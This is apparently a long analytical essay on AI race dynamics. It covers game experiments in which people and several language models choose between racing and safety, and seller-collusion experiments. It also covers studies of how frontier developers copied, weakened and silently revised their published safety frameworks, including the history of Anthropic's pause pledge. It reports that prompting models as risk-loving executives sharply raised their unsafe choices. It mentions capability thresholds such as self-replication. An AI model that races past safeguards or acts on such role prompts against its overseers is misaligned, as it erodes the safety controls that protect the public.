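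In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower races until it catches up, because racing while behind creates no danger. Followers in the experiment were in a similar position, since only a winner could suffer a setback. The results fit the model when both players have been holding back and one of them is behind. In the model, the follower then slows down once it draws level, provided it expects the leader to keep pacing, but the experiment showed little sign of this. Players who had just been unsafe tended to stay unsafe when they were ahead.

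The leaders' behaviour is a little more encouraging. After a round in which both players were safe, a leader's odds of racing were 26% lower for each step of lead. If a comfortable lead makes restraint easier, though, the top US companies can't rely on it much, because by Amodei's account they are only a few months apart.

All these links are associations, because the researchers did not control who fell behind or who met an unsafe rival. An experiment can show the effects of whatever researchers vary at random, but only within the game. Here, anonymous strangers played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. They had no board or investors to answer to and no long-term reputation to protect. A setback ruined only the winner, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms have a reason to hold back because a catastrophe would hit them both.

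The players also had no way to make a pledge or punish a broken one, so the experiment gives evidence about the pressure on safety commitments but not about whether a commitment could withstand it. They saw each other's choices and progress after every round, which is more than frontier developers can see of their rivals. They still raced in more than half of their choices, so visibility alone was not enough to restrain them.

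### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Five of the models have published rates for each level of risk:

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
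|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models responded to the danger more than people did, and the two OpenAI models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 responded most, with nearly all its choices unsafe at 10% danger and safe at 90%. Across the three levels, an average of 33% of its choices were unsafe, which suggests that it was almost always safe at 60% too. These choices earn two players the highest combined payoff. But two copies of one model tend to choose alike, which removes much of the uncertainty about the rival that makes an assurance game difficult and that competing companies face.

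People also differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. A clustering program sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Three patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's play, and two accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54%, was almost the same as people's, but it reacted to different things. The rival's last choice was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but one of the worst predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did.

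Such models may not understand the game well. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% about the current state of a race and 17% about expected payoffs. When the researchers retold the same game as different stories, the share of its choices that were unsafe ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story.

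Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told some models to play an executive with a given attitude to risk, on a six-step scale from cautious to risk-loving. Moving from the cautious end to the risk-loving end raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

These results are poor evidence of how a company would behave, but they show that identical payoffs can produce very different amounts of racing, depending on who is choosing and how the choice is described. Race models that derive behaviour from payoffs alone leave out both factors.

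### Three, four and five companies

The researchers also ran races with three to five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. The steps, the prize and the rule for setbacks stayed the same, but the points for each round now depended on how many companies were safe. If *k* of the *N* companies are safe, each safe company earns 4/*D* − 1 points and each unsafe one earns 6/*D*, where *D* = *k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*). The table shows how these payoffs change the game as the number of companies grows, and what share of choices were unsafe.

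| Companies | Points per round if all are safe | Points per round if all are unsafe | Share of a tied prize | GPT-5-nano unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 33 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 25 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 20 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model raced steadily more as the number of companies grew. This is a poor test of group size, because each added company also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt. With five companies, every company loses money in each round if all of them choose safety, which is not true with three. The researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and they warn against attributing the differences to group size.

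GPT-5.4-nano's rate was about 84% with three companies and about 55% with two. The third competitor may explain this large gap, but so might other differences between the two sets of races, which were not matched.

Falling behind had mixed effects here as well. When GPT-5-nano was given no instruction about its attitude to risk, 20% of its choices were unsafe when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% were unsafe when it was last. When the researchers described its executive as fond of risk, leaders made unsafe choices more often (63%) than companies in last place (50%). The researchers suspect that, as in the human data, this is because companies that race a lot end up in front.

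### Sellers who hold back

Experiments in which people play competing sellers provide much better evidence on group size. Restraint in these experiments means keeping prices high or output low. The same sellers meet repeatedly and nobody can win a lasting lead, so the experiments test the pricing models more directly than they test the race models.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, compared markets with two, three, four and five sellers who chose how much to produce. Sellers held back production more in markets of two than in markets of four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists later experiments with similar results, including one in which restraint increased as the number of sellers fell from six to four and from four to two. In another, pairs of sellers held back more often than groups of three, but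 the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers. Business experience might weaken the effect of the number of sellers, or the sample of managers may have been too small to show it.

The difference between three sellers and four took longer to establish. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments, which had 368 participants. It found that restraint declined when the number of sellers rose from two to three, and again from three to four. *Tacit Collusion*, another meta-analysis of such experiments, found little sign of selective publication, so this seems unlikely to explain the wider pattern.

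This evidence helps settle whether restraint is easier with few firms, as in the pricing models, or harder, as in the copying models. People in these markets behaved as the pricing models predict. That counts against applying the small-number effect directly to frontier developers, but it does not rule the effect out, because a seller in a larger market also gains more by undercutting. Both accounts give reason to doubt that restraint will arise unaided among four to six developers.

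Talking helps sellers collude, even when nobody can enforce their agreements. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, put 168 students into markets with two, four, six or eight sellers. In each period every seller named a price between 0 and 100, and the one with the lowest price supplied all the customers. Most groups played at least 20 periods without communicating, then at least 20 more in which they could type messages to each other for a minute before setting prices. Other groups had the periods with chat first, or never had them, so the researchers could separate the effect of talking from the effect of practice.

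Profits fell as the number of sellers rose, with or without the chat, but the chat raised profits in markets of every size. After the twentieth period, each market had a five in six chance of continuing. By the standard condition from the pricing models, that chance is just high enough for six sellers to sustain high prices and too low for eight, but eight sellers still earned more when they could talk.

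The gain from communication was largest in medium-sized markets. A likely reason is that two sellers can often cooperate without talking, while eight struggle to keep to an agreement even when they can discuss it. Four to six developers would be in the middle of this range.

September's endorsements of a slower pace may have been cheap talk, but in an assurance game such talk can still help if it reduces developers' doubts about one another. Fonseca and Normann found that participants in their experiment used chat to agree on prices and settle conflicts. Groups that had talked first kept cooperating after the researchers switched the chat off.

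Their sellers had two advantages that frontier developers lack. They could talk freely before every decision. Real firms that discuss prices break the law in most jurisdictions, and developers might face legal questions if they agreed to hold back products. The sellers also saw every rival's price as soon as the period ended, so none of them could break a promise in secret, whereas a developer could do so by hiding a model.

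## Studies of the published policies: what was copied and what was weakened

Sellers in the price experiments could see immediately whether a rival had kept its word. Frontier developers can see less of each other's work, but anyone can read their published promises. Several groups of researchers have compared these texts to show which promises spread between companies and how the wording later changed.

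### Signing and publishing

The oldest joint promises date from 2023, when companies promised the White House, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories using only what each company had made public. The companies earned just over half the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, so those that scored zero may have done little or may only have disclosed little.

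At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, list twelve companies that had done so and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made this promise and have no framework either. The practice has therefore spread widely among American developers but hardly at all among Chinese ones.

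### A patchwork of good practice

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. Cohere scored lowest with 8% and Anthropic highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54%.

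The gap between 18% and 54% suggests that companies copied each other only in part, but a gap can also arise without any copying. If two companies each adopted a different half of the list, both would score 50% and the best of each would add up to 100%, even if neither had read the other's framework. The individual criteria are more informative. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model, and most watch for two to four similar dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By contrast, only Anthropic describes in any detail a senior officer responsible for the framework, and only G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal management committee for AI risk. Ten companies have nothing like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives the company's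 safety reports.

Companies therefore seem to have copied the outline of a framework more readily than the roles and committees that might challenge management. They may have taken the outline from the Seoul commitments, in which every signatory agreed to much the same thing, rather than from a rival. Unfamiliarity cannot explain why the committees did not spread, because banks and airlines have had them for decades. Of the four areas, governance has the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the score for the best of every company combined (75%). The gap is narrowest in risk analysis (17% against 39%), where there may not yet be good methods to copy.

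Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, or that smaller companies can make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second suggestion fits the earlier point about contingent costs, which are low for a company far from building a dangerous model.

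The scores need to be read with care because the scale describes an ideal that no AI company was expected to reach, and companies earn points for describing a process, even a badly designed one. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which still had the pause pledge.

### Tracing the changes

A score taken at one moment cannot show whether a company is improving or retreating, so Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks. Seven of the companies had published at least two versions. Zhu chose twelve revisions and traced each commitment from the old text to the new one, which produced 710 entries, including new commitments. Zhu counts any statement of what the company will do as a commitment, from "must" down to "may".

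Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, meaning changes to what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. The companies also added 173 new commitments. This table groups Zhu's counts by company.

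| Company | Existing commitments materially changed | Share weakened, removed or moved | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 117 | 88% | 48 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 94% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 59% | 19 |
| Meta | 24 | 46% | 57 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 69% | 8 |
| Naver | 15 | 73% | 9 |
| xAI | 66 | 65% | 22 |

Meta is the clearest exception. It strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, and it added the most new ones. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision weakened 17 of the 23 commitments it changed, but its April 2026 revision weakened only 6 of 16. One of xAI's four revisions also strengthened more commitments than it weakened, though it changed only four existing ones.

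The 75% figure excludes additions. Including them lowers the weakened share to 48% of all 479 changes, and the record then looks more like an exchange of old promises for new ones. Whether that exchange was fair depends on the content of the new promises, but the count treats a new "may" the same as a new "must". Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. Excluding those 54 mixed cases lowers the share from 75% to 70%.

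The sample also omits seven of the nineteen revisions for which Zhu had both the old and new texts. Five of these are Anthropic revisions published with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu traced one of the five separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found 56 commitments materially unchanged, four weaker and one new. Including small revisions like this one would make frameworks look more stable than they do in the main sample.

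None of these counts measures how much a change matters. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. That counts as one weakened commitment, as does Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause training until adequate security was in place. If a company tightened nine minor promises and dropped the one that might have stopped a dangerous release, 90% of its changes would count as strengthening.

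Some of the changes look important. Google DeepMind used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of the acceleration that would cross one of its thresholds. It now refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which leaves much more room for argument. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but its policy now leaves outside evaluation to its discretion. Meta once said in its framework that it would not release a model it rated as high risk. It now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

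### What the companies told their readers

The first section proposed asking, for every revision, whether the company had said what it was now allowing. Zhu measures nearly the same thing by checking whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. In the other eight revisions, companies clearly identified 36% of the 392 material changes, including additions. They mentioned another 34% vaguely, for instance by naming the group of commitments affected without saying whether they had become stronger or weaker. They did not mention the remaining 30%.

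Zhu's headline figure of 64% comes from a strict measure that counts a vague mention as silence. By that measure, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If only changes that went completely unmentioned are counted, the figures are 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they described weakenings less clearly.

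That finding depends on the least reliable part of the coding. A Claude model first coded the 710 entries using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 entries, had the model repeat the coding three times, and re-examined the 249 entries on which any repeat disagreed with the earlier codes. These later checks lowered the share of changes that companies did not mention at all from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu decided that companies had mentioned some changes vaguely. The strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%.

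Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu's codes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.92 for how a commitment had changed but only about 0.6 for whether the company had announced the change. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. No human other than Zhu coded anything, and shared blind spots among the models could inflate the agreement. Anthropic also makes these models, although its figures in the table show no sign that they treated it leniently.

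The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore better supported than the finding that companies hid them. The statistical test behind the 70% and 52% also assumes that every change is independent, but changes in the same revision usually share an author and a purpose. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. People who write a change log may describe what they meant to achieve and overlook smaller changes, but that would not explain why weakenings get vaguer descriptions.

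Longer explanations of policy revisions were not much more complete. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0, including its reasons for dropping unilateral commitments, but clearly identified only 28 of 86 material changes. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

Readers could easily miss important changes to these policies, as two cases show. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed it to pausing if its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. In the corresponding passage of the October 2024 version, the company says it will "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this change in that version's change log. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed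 the most capable ones available, while the replacement covered only those that would exceed them.

Silent revisions probably fool rivals least, since a company that cares can compare two public documents in minutes. In the race models, restraint failed when developers could build AI systems in secret, which a change log would not prevent. Customers, journalists and most employees are less likely to compare versions, so revising a policy silently mainly protects the company's reputation. That weakens the penalty that was supposed to discourage companies from abandoning a pledge.

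### Measuring risk against rivals

In their frameworks, several developers judge a model's danger partly by what competitors are doing. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind assesses some capabilities relative to "widely available" models, and that the September 2025 version of its framework lets a small increase in risk over competitors' models count in favour of release. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Zhu adds that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection, and that OpenAI states this openly in its change log.

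Each rule sounds reasonable for one company, but risk can build up when every company uses it. Withholding a dangerous capability that is already on sale elsewhere protects few people and gives business to a less careful supplier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made a similar argument against fixed thresholds. But suppose each company may release a model that raises the risk from existing models by up to 5%. If twelve successive releases use the full allowance and each one becomes the new baseline, the risk ends up about 80% higher without any company breaking a promise.

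When a commitment uses widely available models as its baseline, that baseline moves whenever any company releases a risky model, even one that made no commitments. The least careful developer can then loosen the commitments of all the others. The conditional pledges in the evolutionary models were narrower, because they freed a signatory from its pledge only in dealing with a particular rival that had not signed.

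The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B−, the best grade of the nine, because its definitions and accountability rules were the most detailed. Because the grade covers the whole framework, it can be high even when a company has dropped the promise that would cost it the most to keep.

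The index has weaknesses as a measurement. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, not all reviewers graded every area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls.

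These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pause promises, which anyone can check against the policy texts. Zhu's comparisons support that finding for Anthropic and Meta and confirm OpenAI's competitor clause. The institute's and SaferAI's assessments are not fully independent of each other, because the index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to judge the frameworks.

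### Changes in wording and changes in conduct

A company can weaken its published policy without changing its practice, or ignore a policy it has left unchanged. xAI did something closer to the second before it revised its draft framework. The draft, from February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds and said that xAI would share evaluation results. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report of such results, and Stelling and colleagues note that the model's cyber capabilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, in August, omitted the thresholds. A study of the wording alone would date the retreat to August, at least a month after the Grok 4 release.

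The Future of Life Institute graded companies' actual testing separately from their frameworks. Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored slightly lower on testing, OpenAI got the same grade for both, and Google DeepMind scored slightly higher on testing. Such small differences could easily come from the choice of indicators, so the reviewers' specific observations are more informative. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause serious harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Meta's written whistleblower protections scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

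Even these observations depend largely on what companies disclose. For example, the institute could not assess how well companies protect model weights, which was also the weakest area in the White House study. A company with a vague framework would do badly in all of these studies even if its security were excellent, and one with poor security might do well because its framework is detailed.

### When a promise has legal force

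Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a change log covering how and why the framework changed.

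In the payoff tables of the first section, a fine lowers the return from racing and so makes a pledge easier to keep. A fine of $1 million would be tiny next to the cost of a pause, for which that section used an illustrative figure of $1 billion. The publicity and legal risk of an official finding might matter more. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises also has a reason to promise less. This applies to careful companies too, because their lawyers will worry about details the company might fail to deliver.

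There are signs of both effects. The leading companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, and Meta added 57 commitments in April 2026. But Microsoft said it made its reviews less frequent to "align with regulatory obligations", so a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. Anthropic now keeps a compliance document separate from its main framework. In version 3.0 of the main framework, Anthropic dropped detailed plans for security audits, and the closest remaining text is a more general passage in the compliance document. Having two documents may make it easier for a company to promise the legal minimum in one and keep its ambitions in the other, where they might carry less legal risk.

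Zhu compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%, while strict silence rose from 60% to 67%. Neither difference is much evidence of the law's effect, because OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. For the three companies in both groups, the weakening share calculated from Zhu's counts rose instead, from 74% to 78%. Anthropic and xAI weakened a larger share of the commitments they changed after the law than before it, and Google DeepMind weakened a smaller share.

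The law's effective date also doesn't cleanly separate the revisions it influenced from those it didn't. xAI published a revision on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, which counts as "before" even though the company probably wrote it with the law in mind. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for more than a third of the later changes, and the company gave competition as its reason for the main ones. A few more revisions like Google DeepMind's latest, or like Anthropic's, could change the result completely.

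Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, since a company can justify a revision without disclosing all of it. This would make weakening easier to see but would not prevent it. To prevent it, the law would have to specify what a framework must contain. The EU code partly does this by setting criteria for risk management, but it applies only to companies that choose to sign.

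## The pause pledge: how it spread and how it was withdrawn, 2023 to early 2026

The pause pledge would cost a developer more to keep than any other promise in the published frameworks. Anthropic introduced it to the industry on 19 September 2023, in the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures (Anthropic, 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, Anthropic called the pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

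### The original promise

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic based on the American safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals to steal and expensive for states to steal. The company could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

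To determine when to pause, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months to check for improvements made after training. It intended the tests to give early warning, with a roughly sixfold safety margin in effective compute. If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were ready, training could continue. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training while it checked whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, staff would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

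Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It added in a footnote that it would not relax a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were dangerous too, since that "does not mean it is acceptable" for its own to be.

The policy gave Anthropic two ways to loosen its restrictions. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could do so after consulting governments. Anthropic eventually used the second way, which let the board amend the policy at any time after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that Anthropic published the change before acting on it.

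### What other developers copied

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models low, medium, high or critical in several areas of danger. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that rated high or below with safeguards in place. This was in substance a pause pledge. Because OpenAI defined all four ratings at the start, it did not have to promise, as Anthropic had, to define later levels in time.

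Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024 with a softer rule. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add other protections such as more precise tests. The same month, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The pledge was now an industry promise on paper, but a third of the frameworks in METR's comparison still had no conditions for halting development.

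Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical level. But that level covered only models that were "uniquely" dangerous, so a Meta model could fall outside the rule if a rival's model was equally dangerous. xAI dropped its specific thresholds between the draft and final versions of its framework, and a promise to stop can't take effect without a threshold to trigger it.

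Developers therefore copied the idea of stopping at a danger level much more readily than the footnote that excluded rivals from the calculation. They may not have got the idea from Anthropic, which credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that became METR, with developing the general design. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic counts the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its policy's successes. The order of publication is consistent with that claim, but also with several companies taking advice from the same people.

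### How the pledge loosened

Anthropic's first major revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But if the safeguards were late, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could now approve interim measures that gave the same assurance and were quicker to put in place. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it expected to do this rarely. Anthropic kept the pause for one case, when a model still in training matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.

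The new version also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. Anthropic said that frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. That is plausible, but the change also meant that a model could improve for longer before anyone checked whether a pause was due.

Anthropic made the larger change in a footnote to the rules on amending the policy, where it introduced its competitor clause on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It had rejected that argument in another footnote a year earlier.

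Anthropic withdrew its promise about ASL-4 in stages. In October 2024, it was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards. Its March 2025 revision added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. The revision also dropped the general promise to define each level before reaching the one below, because Anthropic judged that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Anthropic had named some dangers beyond ASL-3 before it first applied ASL-3 protections that May, which partly met the original promise. But Williams and Freund note that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, so nobody could have said what would end a pause at that level.

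Another revision, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. The revision made the standard easier to meet in the same month it first applied.

A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. The company kept its system of tracking dangerous capabilities but added a competitor clause reserving the right to "adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

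The competitor clauses differ in what sets them off and in what the company owes the public afterwards:

| Policy | What sets the clause off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state | Consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
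| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm and announce the change, check that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |

OpenAI's clause is the more demanding of the last two. It applies only after a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast about a model that nobody outside the rival had seen. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could still loosen its own considerably.

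### What version 3.0 still requires

Anthropic never used its clause, and on 24 February 2026 it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) described the main improvement as separating what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the two in adjoining columns. In the industry column, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument, at each level of danger, that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

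Anthropic's own column, which lists what it will do regardless of its rivals, is more modest. It will keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as those of ASL-3, and extend them to more uses if models become able to help experts create new weapons. Once a model can greatly accelerate AI research, the company will also carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry protect weights against the best-equipped states, which its old policy had seemed to require of the company itself.

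Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It must also describe the competition and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

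An appendix about competitors still contains a duty to delay. The first three rows of this table summarise that duty, and the last row describes a case for which the appendix contains no commitment.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
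| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several developers are close together, and at least one cannot make a strong argument for safety | No duty to delay |

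Anthropic currently counts a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also had a lower threshold. If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to show how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has no such threshold, and its removal may matter more in practice than the loss of some thresholds that models are further from reaching.

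In the second row, Anthropic resembles a player in the assurance game who stays safe if the others do, but it has set the required confidence very high. If it had three rivals, judged each one separately, and wanted to be 90% sure that all three were careful, it would need to be about 97% sure of each. In the first section's example, a developer needed to be only one third confident in its rival.

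The rule also cannot start restraint where none exists. If four developers adopt it and none can yet make a strong argument for safety, none has to stop. If three of them develop such an argument, the fourth must stop until it can make one too. The rule could help keep a safe industry safe, but the first three developers would need other reasons to develop their arguments.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

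Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Some of the race models support part of Anthropic's argument, because in them one developer slowing down alone does not reduce the danger when the developers are tied.

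The record neither confirms nor refutes this argument. No frontier developer had tried a long pause alone, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead by the time of the change, and a leader can pause for as long as its lead lasts without letting a less careful rival past. The argument therefore justifies only a limit on how long Anthropic would pause. Version 3.0 would not require even a pause of a few weeks, because with rivals only months behind, Anthropic would have no clear evidence that none of them would soon catch up.

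Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, puts more weight on flaws in the old design. He thinks companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely in advance, and so risk committing to the wrong thing. The old thresholds also required security that Anthropic could not achieve in time. Williams and Freund report his claim that nobody can currently achieve the highest level of protection against theft by states, as defined by the research organisation RAND. By his account, Anthropic would have had to either pause for a very long time or avoid pausing by misjudging the danger.

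The ASL-3 protections show that a binding target can work when a company is able to meet it. Anthropic promised them in 2023 and put them in place in 2025, and even Mowshowitz counts this as a success. This is good evidence that a framework can get a company to spend money on safety, but no evidence that it can get one to pause, since Anthropic didn't have to pause to meet this target.

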